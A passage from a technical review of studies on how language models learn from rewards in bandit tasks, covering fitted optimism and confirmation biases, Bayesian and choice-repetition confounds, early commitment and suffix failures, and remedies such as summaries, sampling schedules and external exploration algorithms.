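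In the third experiment, half of the 12 blocks mixed 40 choices by Claude with 40 by another player. The prompt listed the other player's choices in lines such as "someone else played Machine H and received 1.0 point". The other player used both machines equally often, and those results did not count toward Claude's total. Claude still used them, and its final regret was 0.02 in the mixed blocks, compared with 0.07 in the blocks without another player.

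For Claude's own choices, the fitted rates were 0.35 for good results and 0.08 for bad ones. For the other player's visits, the probability that a single rate was better than two was 0.77. This is fairly weak evidence that the rates are equal, because BIC penalizes the extra rate. Schubert and colleagues conclude that Claude weighs a result differently depending on whether Claude controlled the choice.

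The rate for good results here was less than half that in the first experiment, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. The two tasks differed in payouts, wording and block length.

### People and small trained transformers

Schubert and colleagues took their designs from human experiments by Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) and Chambon and colleagues (2020). People showed all three patterns: an optimism bias for the chosen option, the reverse for the unchosen one, and equal learning rates when someone else made the choice. People's optimism bias in the first task was smaller than Claude's.

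*Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* measures the size of the bias by dividing the difference between the two rates by their sum. Claude's rates in the first experiment give 0.79. In one of the paper's human experiments, the more biased half of the participants averaged 0.76 and the less biased half 0.11. This puts Claude close to the more biased half, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and fitting methods differed.

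Schubert and colleagues also used meta-reinforcement learning to train small transformers on the same three kinds of task, drawing each machine's chance of winning at random between 0 and 1. The networks received numbers rather than text. These encoded the previous choice, its reward and the position in the task, and in the later tasks also whether a choice was free or forced. With their weights fixed after training, the networks did better than both Claude and people on all three tasks. Their fitted learning rates showed the same three patterns.

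Networks trained this way are known to approach the best possible strategy for their tasks. Schubert and colleagues therefore suggest that the asymmetry may be rational, at least in tasks like these, and that "bias" may be the wrong word for it in people too.

### An unbiased learner that looks biased

The argument that the asymmetry is rational depends on the fitted learning rates reflecting how the learner actually updates. In *Bias or Optimality?*, Godara (2025) tested the fitting method on simulated players that saw the results of both arms and updated their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Constant learning rates fitted to these players' choices showed both a positivity bias and a confirmation bias.

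The Bayesian learner's shrinking learning rate is the same for wins and losses, as a short derivation shows. Suppose an arm has produced s wins in n observations, and every success rate was equally likely at the start. The expected success rate is then (s + 1) / (n + 2). Another win changes it to (s + 2) / (n + 3), so the increase is

(s + 2) / (n + 3) − (s + 1) / (n + 2) = (n − s + 1) / ((n + 2)(n + 3))

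The prediction error for that win was

1 − (s + 1) / (n + 2) = (n − s + 1) / (n + 2)

The learning rate, which is the change divided by the prediction error, is 1 / (n + 3). A loss lowers the expected rate by (s + 1) / ((n + 2)(n + 3)), to (s + 1) / (n + 3). The prediction error is −(s + 1) / (n + 2), so the learning rate is again 1 / (n + 3).

The two rates are therefore equal at every step, and by the twenty-first result both have shrunk to 1/23.

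A model with constant rates has trouble reproducing this. Suppose a Bayesian player has seen 10 wins and 5 losses on a machine, so it values the machine at 11/17 ≈ 0.65. It takes six straight losses to bring that value below 0.5, as many as the biased learner in the table needed after its single win. Early in the task, after one win and no losses, the Bayesian player needs only two. No single constant rate can produce both the large early steps and the later persistence. Two constant rates come closer, because wins can then raise a value a lot while losses lower it only a little.

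Godara's own explanation is based on how often players switch arms. Suppose there are two arms that each give a reward half the time. Godara's equations imply that for a learner with a constant learning rate of 1/3, the values of the two arms typically differ by about 0.32, and each new result moves a value by about 0.17. The order of the values therefore often reverses, and the player switches. For the Bayesian player, the typical gap is 0.25 after two results from each arm and still 0.14 after twenty, when a new result moves a value by only about 0.02. Later results rarely close a gap created by early luck, so the player seldom switches. A confirmation bias also reduces switching, because it drives the two values further apart. This is why a model with constant learning rates shows a confirmation bias when fitted to the Bayesian player's choices.

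The same question is open for people. Godara refitted the human choices from *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, and the Bayesian model had the best average BIC, at 22.1, compared with 23.3 for the confirmation-bias model and 24.6 for a model with a single constant learning rate. These differences are small compared with the variation between participants (a standard deviation of about 12), and Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian.

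Harada (2020), in *Learning From Success or Failure?*, got a similar result with a different kind of changing rate. 113 students played a gambling game with four decks of cards. A model with two constant learning rates showed the usual positivity bias, even with a correction for repeated choices. The bias disappeared when the rates could rise and fall with the size of recent prediction errors. Neither version was clearly better, since each fitted some students' choices better than the other did. Students with a larger bias under the constant-rate version also earned less, so this asymmetry does not always help.

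Godara does not discuss trained transformers, but the result affects how to interpret them. If Schubert and colleagues' networks are close to optimal, they should behave much like a Bayesian player, whose learning rates for good and bad outcomes are equal and shrink over time. The asymmetry would then most likely come from fitting constant rates, and would not be evidence that learning more from good outcomes is rational. If the networks are far from optimal, their behavior can't show what is rational.

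These two cases differ somewhat. Godara analyzes tasks in which players see both results and so have no reason to explore, although Godara expects a similar analysis to work when they see only one. The networks' training also gave less weight to later rewards, so that a reward five choices ahead counted only about a third as much as an immediate one. This makes exploration less worthwhile, which is another reason for the networks to switch rarely.

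### A tendency to repeat choices

A player may also tend to repeat its last choice whatever the result. This is plausible in language models, since GPT-3 favoured the more familiar slot machine and the models that Wang and colleagues tested rarely switched.

A tendency to repeat choices can easily be mistaken for a learning bias. Suppose a player has chosen X once, both values started at 0.5, and β is 5. The biased learner has a learning rate of 0.87 for good outcomes and 0.10 for bad ones, and no tendency to repeat. The unbiased learner has a rate of 0.485 for both, but its softmax formula includes a bonus for the option it chose last, which here adds 0.96 to β × (value of X − value of Y). The table gives the probability that each learner chooses X again.

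| Result of the first choice | Biased learner | Unbiased learner that repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Loss | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Not shown | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The two are indistinguishable after a win or a loss. They differ only when the player makes a choice but doesn't see the result, which never happens in the standard task.

*Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) studied the problem with simulated players. When players had equal learning rates and a tendency to repeat choices, fitting the two-rate model produced a false learning bias, whether they saw the result of one option or both. Fitting a model with a repetition term but no separate rates produced the reverse error, a false tendency to repeat in players that had a learning bias. A hybrid model with both features could usually separate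 bias from repetition.

The hybrid model keeps a second number for each option, called a choice trace, which rises when the player chooses that option and decays when the player chooses another, regardless of reward. Sugawara and Katahira tested the model on 143 people in each version of the task. The usual biases appeared when they fitted the ordinary two-rate model. These biases disappeared when they added a trace covering several past choices, but not when the trace covered only the last one. They also tested two published datasets in which earlier studies had reported a bias, and the bias remained in only one.

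Repetition could also explain Schubert and colleagues' other two results. When both machines' results are visible, a tendency to repeat adds to the effect of results that favor the last choice and offsets the effect of results that count against it. In a fit without a repetition term, this would appear as a confirmation bias, as it did for the simulated players. When someone else plays, the model has made no choice to repeat. With the numbers from the table, another player's win on X would raise the unbiased learner's probability of choosing X to 0.77, and a loss would lower it to 0.23. These effects are equal in size, so the fit would show no asymmetry.

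None of the models fitted to Claude's choices included a repetition term. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could have produced the pattern, but say that experiments with people had not yet substantiated the alternatives. Sugawara and Katahira had published evidence for one of these alternatives three years earlier.

### The case for a real bias

These objections show that Claude's choices could look biased without a bias, but they don't rule one out. People may learn at different rates from good and bad outcomes and also tend to repeat their choices. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of nine human datasets that found evidence for both.

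Hoxha and colleagues also tested whether a bias would be useful by simulating populations of 1,000 players over 200 generations, in which the most accurate players left more descendants. With arms that gave rewards 25 and 75 per cent of the time, a positivity bias emerged in all 100 reruns that started from random settings, while a tendency to repeat choices emerged in only 36. With arms at 45 and 95 per cent, 64 per cent of the reruns evolved the opposite bias. Losses are rare in that environment, and learning more from rare results generally helps.

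This supports the idea that a bias can be rational, but the simulated players could only have constant learning rates, so a shrinking rate could not evolve. A bias may just have been the best substitute available. Godara makes the same criticism of earlier studies in which a confirmation bias increased rewards.

The size of Claude's bias also matters somewhat, because an exact Bayesian player that starts with every success rate equally likely never uses a learning rate above 1/3, far below Claude's 0.87. The comparison isn't decisive, since a fit can compensate for a higher learning rate with a lower inverse temperature, and nobody seems to have checked what learning rates a fit would give for a Bayesian player in Claude's task.

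The experiment with the other player provides the best reply to the Bayesian objection. A Bayesian player would use a result the same way no matter who made the choice. If replacing "you" with "someone else" changed how much a win counted, shrinking learning rates could not explain the change.

Schubert and colleagues' third experiment isn't a clean test of this, because more than the wording changed. The other player divided its visits evenly between the machines, while Claude was free to favour one, and only Claude's own lines recorded choices that it could repeat. The trained transformers are a further reason for caution, because they showed the same difference between free and forced choices although they received a code rather than sentences. The meaning of the words "someone else" can't have produced the difference in those networks.

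A task without rewards gives cleaner evidence on attribution. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), language models were more reluctant to change an answer when they could see that they had given it. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model, so the answer's presence in the input alone cannot explain it. Telling a language model who gave an answer can therefore affect its decisions, but whether this also affects how it learns from rewards remains to be tested.

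### Evidence from other language models

No study appears to have repeated Schubert and colleagues' three experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest replications used models from 2024 or earlier.

In CogBench, Coda-Forno and colleagues ran many models on the four-casino task, ten times each. Of the seven well-known models they examined most closely, all except Google's text-bison showed a very strong optimism bias. They measured this bias as the difference between two constant learning rates, with no term for repetition, so both objections apply.

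With neutral wording, Hayes and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral had average learning rates of 0.48 for results that confirmed expectations and 0.17 for results that contradicted them. The tasks always showed the results of all available machines. Hayes and colleagues note that such a difference makes the fitted model repeat its choices, but they did not fit repetition separately.

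The prompts may have left out the models' choices, since their description mentions only the payouts and those in the earlier eight-machine study omitted the choices. If so, the models had no record of what they had chosen and could hardly have favoured results that supported it. The difference between the two learning rates would then have to come from something other than confirmation bias, such as a learning rate that shrinks over time.

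Two newer models behaved quite differently. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, on four tasks of 100 choices each, with the results of both options shown. In one task, only one of the two options paid out on each trial. When the history was presented as a chat, both models chose the option that had just paid out almost every time. When each prompt listed the full history, they did so on 87 to 88 per cent of trials, compared with 58 per cent for people.

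A player with a strong confirmation bias would often stay with its choice after a loss, but in the chat version these models almost never did. A shrinking learning rate doesn't describe them either, because the latest result outweighed everything before it. Horowitz and Plonsky did not fit learning rates, but the choices are so regular that a fit is hardly necessary. Still, the models' averages over whole tasks looked much like those of people.

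Zhang used a learning model that avoids the first objection. Its learning rate is Bayesian, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates when payouts are fixed, and the model also includes a repetition term. It does not have separate rates for good and bad results, so it can't show whether any asymmetry remains after accounting for the other two explanations. In the two-armed task with fixed payouts, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, repeated their choices less than people did. The tendency to repeat evidently varies between models and tasks, so researchers would need to measure it in each case.

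### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simplest check would be to simulate an exact Bayesian player in Schubert and colleagues' four casinos and fit its choices in the same way as Claude's. If its fitted learning rates were near 0.87 and 0.10, shrinking rates alone would be enough to explain the first experiment. If they were much closer together, something else would have to explain the remaining difference.

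Another step is to fit a combined model that has separate learning rates for good and bad results, lets those rates shrink over time, and includes a choice trace to capture repetition. Researchers would first have to show that they can recover all these parameters from simulated choices. Even then, they would need to interpret the repetition term carefully. When Zhang fitted it to choices by UCB, Thompson sampling and a greedy rule with occasional random choices, all three appeared to have a tendency to repeat, although they have no rule for repeating and keep choosing an arm only for as long as it looks best.

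Language models also allow a more direct approach than fitting, because the experimenter can write any history into the prompt. The table gives the predictions for three short histories in which a model sees results only for X and then chooses between X and Y.

| History in the prompt | Higher rate for good results | Equal, shrinking rates | Equal rates and repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose X once, result not shown | No preference | No preference | Prefers X |
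| The model chose X three times: one win, then two losses | Prefers X | Prefers Y | Depends on the strength of the repetition |
| Someone else chose X three times, with the same results | Prefers X, unless the bias applies only to the model's own choices | Prefers Y | Prefers Y |

The second and third histories differ only in wording, which removes the problem with the other player's evenly divided visits. The first history would still be needed as a control, because "you chose" could also make a model more likely to repeat a choice. The test would need many runs with shuffled names, and a model might infer something from a missing result.

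Godara proposes a test to distinguish Bayesian players from those with a confirmation bias, based on the values they reach by the end of a task. A Bayesian player's estimates approach the true payout rates, while a biased player's remain wrong. Once a player has learned the original machines, the experimenter offers a choice between one of them and a new machine whose payout rate lies between the values that the two accounts predict for the old one. For example, Claude's fitted learning rates would give a machine that pays out 25 per cent of the time a value of about 0.74. Claude should then choose it over a new machine that pays out half the time, whereas a Bayesian player would choose the new one.

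In Godara's version, the player learns about the new machine in separate training. This could spoil the test, because a biased learner would also overrate the new machine, at about 0.90, and choose it after all. With a language model, the experimenter can avoid this by stating the new machine's odds in the prompt.

Schubert and colleagues suggest looking at tasks in which the asymmetry is harmful. Hoxha and colleagues' simulations point to one candidate, a pair of arms that both give rewards often. A player that adapts its learning to the task should lose or even reverse its optimism there, while a fixed bias would persist and reduce the player's rewards.

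## Why models stop exploring too early

A learning bias or a habit of repeating choices does the most harm when a player stops trying an arm altogether. In March 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether language models avoid this, and later studies have often reused their task and measures.

### Five buttons and 32 prompts

The main task has five buttons. One gives a reward 60 per cent of the time, each of the other four does so 40 per cent of the time, and the player has 100 rounds. The models tested were Llama 2 13B and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

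The prompt varied in five ways, with two options each, which makes 32 prompts. The scenario involved coloured buttons or advertisements. The task description was neutral or hinted that the player should balance exploration and exploitation. The history was a raw list of rounds or a summary with each button's number of presses and average reward. The model answered at once or reasoned first. Its answer was either one button or a probability for each button, which the program used to draw one. GPT-4 was expensive at the time, so it was run on only ten combinations of prompt and sampling temperature, ten times each.

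Almost every combination led either to suffix failures or to uniform failures, in which the model keeps choosing all the buttons about equally often and makes little use of what it has learned about them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted a run as a suffix failure if the model never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. To detect uniform failures, they multiplied the least-pressed button's share of rounds by five, so pressing all five buttons equally often scores 1. The table gives their results for GPT-4 and three algorithms. Reward is scaled so that always pressing a worse button averages 0 and always pressing the best one averages 1.

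| Player | Suffix failures | Evenness | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Basic, with a request to reason | 50% | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Basic, with a summary | 60% | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Basic, with a hint to explore | 70% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Basic, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
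| Hint, summary and a request to reason | 30% | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| The same, with a reminder to reason | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Adding only reasoning, only the summary or only the hint did not help GPT-4. Asking it for probabilities eliminated suffix failures but led to uniform failures. In longer tests of 200 rounds, GPT-4 kept pressing its least-pressed button at about the same rate throughout, whereas UCB and Thompson sampling press theirs less and less. GPT-4 also earned much less than they did. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4. Llama 2 had suffix failures at least as often as the greedy rule, and far more often with some prompts.

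### Why average reward hides the problem

GPT-4 with the basic prompt looks better than UCB if we compare only their rewards, although it abandoned the best button in half of its runs. This comparison is unreliable because 100 rounds are too few and the average of ten runs is too noisy. Over 100 rounds, the best button gives 60 rewards on average and any other gives 40. UCB collects about 51 because it spends many rounds exploring. A model that settles on the best button in half of its runs and on a worse one in the rest averages 50. Its totals cluster around 60 and 40, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 3.5 rewards, which is too large to distinguish the model from UCB.

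Suffix failures show up much sooner: UCB had them in 2 of 100 runs, and GPT-4 in 5 of 10. They also predict later losses, because a run stuck on a worse button loses 0.2 rewards in every remaining round. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the basic prompt to 500 rounds, more than 60 per cent of GPT-4's 20 runs had suffix failures, and this time GPT-4 earned clearly less reward than the algorithms.

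How often models fail also depends on the gap between the payout rates. In an easier version with four buttons, where the best paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent, most GPT-4 prompts had no suffix failures, although the model chose greedily nearly all the time. Greedy choices often succeed when one option is this much better than the rest. The unequal planets in the 2026 rigidity study had the same two payout rates, so the models' high scores there are weak evidence of how well they explore.

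The problem is harder to spot in a single choice. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 ready-made histories of 30 rounds and recorded only its next button press. The results depended heavily on how the history was produced. Even UCB picked a least-tried button 46 per cent of the time after random histories and 9 per cent after its own. Two prompts that failed over full runs looked normal by this test.

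### The one prompt that worked

One prompt avoided both failures. It combined the hint, the summary and a request to reason, which it repeated at the end, and was used with a sampling temperature of zero. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when the request appeared only in the opening instructions, so the table's row for "a request to reason" is not a fair test of reasoning. In a longer test, with 40 runs of 200 rounds each, GPT-4 with this prompt had suffix failures in 3 per cent of runs. It took the greedy choice on 68 per cent of rounds, close to the 66 per cent for Thompson sampling.

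Krishnamurthy and colleagues emphasize the importance of summarizing the history, because suffix failures rose to 12 per cent when they replaced the summary with the raw history. That is about 5 runs in 40 instead of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reasoning probably helped more, since 7 of 10 runs failed when the prompt had the hint and the raw history but no reasoning, though this was in the shorter task. The hint's effect is unknown because they never removed only the hint from the winning prompt.

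With only the summary, GPT-4 pressed the button with the best average on 99 per cent of rounds, almost exactly the greedy rule. Correct averages alone favour greedy choice. To explore, a player also has to consider how few presses each average is based on, and the hint and the reasoning seem to have helped with this.

### Misreading the history

An older model could also drop the best arm because it misread a long list of results. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) isolated this problem by testing exploitation and exploration separately. The exploitation test gave the model a finished history with the same number of results for each of five arms and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, especially when the history was long or the top two averages were close. GPT-5-mini was right every time.

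This partly explains the failures of 2024 and suggests that summaries should matter less for newer models. But exploitation isn't solved in general. In a harder kind of task, the reward also depends on a situation that changes from round to round, so there is no short table of averages to work from. On such tasks, GPT-5.2 did worse than linear regression, a simple statistical method. It did worse even on a text-based task whose rewards did not follow a linear rule, where regression found the best action only 70 per cent of the time.

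### Greediness, copying and unused reasoning

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2026, first released in April 2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues looked for the causes in smaller open models. They mainly studied Google's Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, and report that the same biases appear in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

Their first measure is coverage, the share of buttons that a model has pressed at least once. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the 2B model covered 40 per cent and the two larger ones 65 per cent. Coverage stalled after about ten rounds. Without reasoning, every model tried only about a quarter of the buttons. With twenty buttons, even the largest models covered only 45 per cent. Pressing buttons at random for 50 rounds would cover more than 99 per cent of ten buttons and about 92 per cent of twenty. The models found a button with reasonably good rewards among the first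 few they tried and kept pressing it.

The second cause is that models copy actions that appear often in the prompt. Schmied and colleagues put random histories in the prompt and then repeated the last action up to 100 times. The 2B model chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, even when its reward was low, and grew more certain with each repetition. The 27B model did so only 14 per cent of the time and grew less certain with repetition. It usually chose the action with the best reward so far. Scale therefore mostly removed the copying but not the greediness. At least in small models, copying may also be one source of the tendency to repeat choices, which complicates fitted learning rates.

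The third cause is that a model may not act on what it has worked out. Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB algorithm, compute each button's index and act on the result. It correctly identified the button with the highest index on about 90 per cent of steps (the paper's text gives 87 per cent, but its table adds up to 90). However, it both reasoned correctly and pressed that button on only 22 per cent of all steps. On another 58 per cent, it reasoned correctly but pressed the button with the highest index among those it had already tried.

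The button with the highest index among those tried can differ from the button with the highest index overall only while some button is still untried. So the 58 per cent measures how often the model presses an already tried button just after working out that the algorithm calls for a new one.

The models did much better when they were forced to press every button once at the start. Schmied and colleagues conclude that the models choose well once they have enough information. This may overstate the models' ability, because the greedy rule in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' comparison also started by pressing each button once, and it still stopped pressing the best button in nearly half of its runs. Schmied and colleagues' fifty rounds are hardly enough to reveal such failures. With twenty buttons, fifty rounds are so few that the larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB, a result Schmied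 and colleagues themselves call an artefact.

### What training on rewards changed

Schmied and colleagues then fine-tuned the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. The models wrote their own reasoning before each press, and training made the reasoning and presses that led to high rewards more likely. Answers without a valid button received a penalty. Training ran for 30,000 updates on bandits from a pool of 512, and the tests used other bandits.

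Regret fell for both models. The 2B model's coverage of ten buttons first dropped and then rose by about 12 points, to roughly half of the buttons. The model also copied less often, choosing the most frequent action 35 per cent of the time instead of 70 after histories with at most ten repetitions. It still copied a lot after long repetitions.

An extra reward for pressing an untried button, given only during training, raised coverage from 50 to 70 per cent, so ordinary rewards evidently encouraged too little exploration. Reasoning was also essential, since the 2B model trained to answer immediately barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. Raising the 2B model's reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought it to the level of the trained 9B model.

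In these tests, training a model to imitate an exploration algorithm worked better than training it on reward. A 2B model fine-tuned on 32,000 runs of UCB reached about the same regret as UCB. EVOLvE also trains models on the runs of exploration algorithms. However, lower regret doesn't guarantee better exploration. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), trained 7B models had lower regret than the model they started from but more suffix failures, which are runs where the model never chooses the best option again after some point.

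### Plans to explore that lead to familiar choices

The outputs of newer models often mention exploration. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models had to find good proteins, catalysts or reaction recipes by proposing 3 to 10 experiments in each of ten rounds. Each dataset had between 301 and 159,129 candidates, so the models could not test them all.

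The models' reasoning mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of cases. Another language model read the reasoning and estimated which options the models believed in. These estimated beliefs matched the proposals well, with a correlation of 0.76. The models' proposals were therefore consistent with their written reasoning, unlike Gemma 2's. But the strength of their stated intention to explore had a correlation of about zero with the novelty of their proposals, measured by how many components differed from those of earlier candidates.

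The two findings are compatible because "exploring" is vague in a space this large. Suppose the best recipe so far combines a certain solvent, base and catalyst. A model can output a plan to explore and then swap only the solvent. This follows the plan, but the new recipe differs from a known one in a single component. Akke and colleagues compared the models with several statistical methods, and only directed evolution, which always changes one component of the best candidate, stayed closer to its earlier candidates than the models did. Models that reasoned stayed closer to theirs than models that didn't.

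They also found that the models overreact to new results. A rational learner shouldn't be able to predict which way its beliefs will change next, because it would already have made any change it could foresee. The language models' changes were predictable, and the models tended to lower their ratings of options they had rated highly. Their beliefs changed about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. This would favour early commitment, since the first few results largely determine which options the model tries next.

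Two interventions widened the models' search. Giving some models a tool that predicted each candidate's value and the uncertainty of that prediction brought them about halfway to the statistical methods that seek out uncertain candidates. Removing the list of past experiments from the prompt, so that the model learned about them only through the tool, brought them to the level of Thompson sampling. This suggests that seeing past results in the prompt leads models to choose similar candidates, but it doesn't show that a model with neither the history nor the tool would explore, because the tool was suggesting most of the candidates. The scores varied too much between datasets to show whether the wider search produced better candidates.

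Akke and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of competence and argue that neither instructions nor rewards would fix it. Explicitly instructing the model to explore left all their exploration measures unchanged. Their claim about rewards is an inference, and Schmied and colleagues' results are a reason to test it. Exploring a ten-button bandit only requires pressing a new button, so training can make a model do that more often. But finding the uncertain regions among 159,000 proteins requires a calculation that training may or may not teach.

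### Proposing options

For exploration, Harris and Slivkins gave the models a different job, and the models did it well. The model proposes a short list of options from a description of the task and never sees a reward. An ordinary UCB program then plays a 1,000-round bandit with those options as the arms.

In one task, the options were 1,682 films and the rewards came from a particular user's ratings. UCB collected 735 rewards on average with ten films proposed by Mistral-7B, 672 with ten from Qwen-2.5, and 570 with ten random films. When Mistral-7B proposed 19 films, the total fell to 675, probably because the extra suggestions were weaker and UCB had to use rounds trying them. In another task, GPT-4o suggested titles for research papers from their abstracts, and its suggestions were closer to the true titles than those of a program that picked from existing titles.

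These proposals come before any reward, so they reflect prior knowledge rather than in-context reinforcement learning. That knowledge can mislead a model when an option's name suggests the wrong value, a bias that *Semantic Bandits* (2026) studies. Still, the results suggest that language models are good at narrowing a huge set of meaningful options to a few plausible ones, which a few lines of code can then test repeatedly.

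### Remedies that leave the weights alone

The summary that worked for GPT-4 did not work for a newer model in a similar test. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model choose which of two other models would answer each arithmetic question. One of these helpers was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The prompt showed how often the model had used each helper and how well each had done. GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B all tended to settle on one helper within the first few of 50 rounds, and in many of the 30 runs they settled on the worse one.

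Settling on one helper early loses few correct answers over 50 rounds. Using the worse helper throughout loses five on average, so a model that settled on it in half of its runs would lose an average of 2.5 per run, the same as if it had alternated between the two. Fifty rounds are also too few to reliably tell a helper that is right 60 per cent of the time from one that is right 50 per cent of the time. Settling early is worrying mainly in longer tasks, where a player that kept checking both helpers would eventually find the better one.

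Another option is to change how the model's answer is drawn. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on a 500-round bandit with the same gap of 0.2 as in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main task. The method, DORA, asks the model for several candidate actions at once. It scores each one by the probability the model assigns to its tokens, and lowers the score if some tokens are much less probable than others. It then draws one action using a softmax over these scores, with inverse temperature λ.

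DORA sets λ in advance, raising it from 0 to 40 over the run in the bandit. Suppose one button scores 0.3 higher than another. At λ = 0 the player is equally likely to choose either, at λ = 5 it is about 4.5 times as likely to choose the higher-scoring button, and at λ = 40 it is more than 100,000 times as likely. The player therefore starts by choosing at random among the candidates and ends by following the model's preference.

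| Method | Suffix failures | Presses of the best button | Regret after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DORA | 0% | 70% | 28.7 |
| Greedy rule | 47% | 52% | 48.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 74% | 25.7 |
| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |

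At temperature 0, the figures match Llama pressing a single button for all 500 rounds and happening to start with the best one in 2 of 20 runs. That would be worse than greedy play, because a greedy player switches when its button's average falls below another's.

Gurjar and colleagues object to high temperatures because temperature acts on single tokens. A different token may only reword an action or make it invalid, and the randomness doesn't fade as evidence accumulates. These objections are sound in text games, where an action is a whole sentence. In this bandit, though, a temperature of 1.5 removed the suffix failures and produced most of the reduction in regret. DORA's schedule also requires knowing the task's length in advance.

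A more dependable remedy is to use an exploration algorithm that already works. When Gemma 2 27B did all the steps of UCB in text, it computed the indices well but then did not use them to choose. A program that read the indices and picked the option with the highest index would have made the right choice on about 90 per cent of steps. Gurjar and colleagues mention a more ambitious version by Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), who divide posterior sampling, a generalisation of Thompson sampling, into separate subtasks for language models.

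The program can also make the whole choice. Choi and colleagues extended their helper task to groups of models that consult one another, and used a variant of UCB to choose which helper each model should ask, based on features such as the helper's past success and how much its answer differed from the model's own. Performance improved across seven models. A language model given the same information and told to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than choosing helpers at random.

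### The newest models with published tests

A search of preprints in December 2026 found no bandit test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading public models. The most recent related evidence is an October paper, *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), which simulates a laboratory search with 60 noisy measurements. Each candidate is a string of four letters, and only 7 per cent of the 160,000 candidates work at all. Each measurement can test a new candidate or retest an old one, and only the true value of the final pick counts. The search starts from a candidate worth 6.87, and the best candidate is worth 8.76.

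| Player | Measurements spent on re-tests | Value of the final pick |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 |

The simple rule re-tests its best candidate once per round and uses its other three measurements on untried candidates that differ from that best candidate by one letter. All five models ended with a worse pick than the rule did. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 mostly stopped looking for new candidates. Caution about noise can't be the main reason, because they used between half and nearly all of their measurements on re-tests even when every reading was exact, so re-testing could add nothing.

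When Karim and Keon gave these three models a summary of each candidate's average reading, the share of re-tests changed by at most five percentage points. Giving them a list of ten untried candidates reduced that share sharply. In a version built from real protein data, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per search without the list, and their final picks improved by more than three units with it. The letters were scrambled, so the models couldn't use knowledge of proteins to think of candidates. This fits Harris and Slivkins' finding that models propose good options when the options mean something.

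Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It searched about as widely as the simple rule but relied on lucky readings, and in 78 per cent of its searches it had measured its final pick only once. This happened even though the model sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens of reasoning before a single round.

Two of the older failures have shrunk. GPT-5-mini no longer misreads short bandit histories, and Gemma 2 27B already rarely copied frequent actions. The uniform failures came mainly from asking GPT-4 for probabilities, a set-up the newer studies don't repeat. But early commitment persists in GPT-5 with two helpers and in three of Karim and Keon's five models. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), agents also reused strategies that had worked before, while people varied theirs more from one attempt to the next. The exceptions are GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept trying new candidates,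 and the reasoning models Zhang tested in 2025, which explored about as much as people did when payouts stayed fixed.

Testing the leading models on the original task would take only 2,000 answers per prompt, enough for twenty runs of 100 rounds. A suffix failure rate near 50 per cent would be obvious in that many runs.

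## Rewards attached to meaningful words and written answers

In most practical tasks, unlike bandit tasks with coloured buttons, the options have meaningful names or the model has to write something. The model can then do well, and even improve over a run, while learning little from its rewards. To measure what it learns from them, an experimenter has to vary the rewards separately from the words.

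### Sorting bank queries with right-or-wrong feedback

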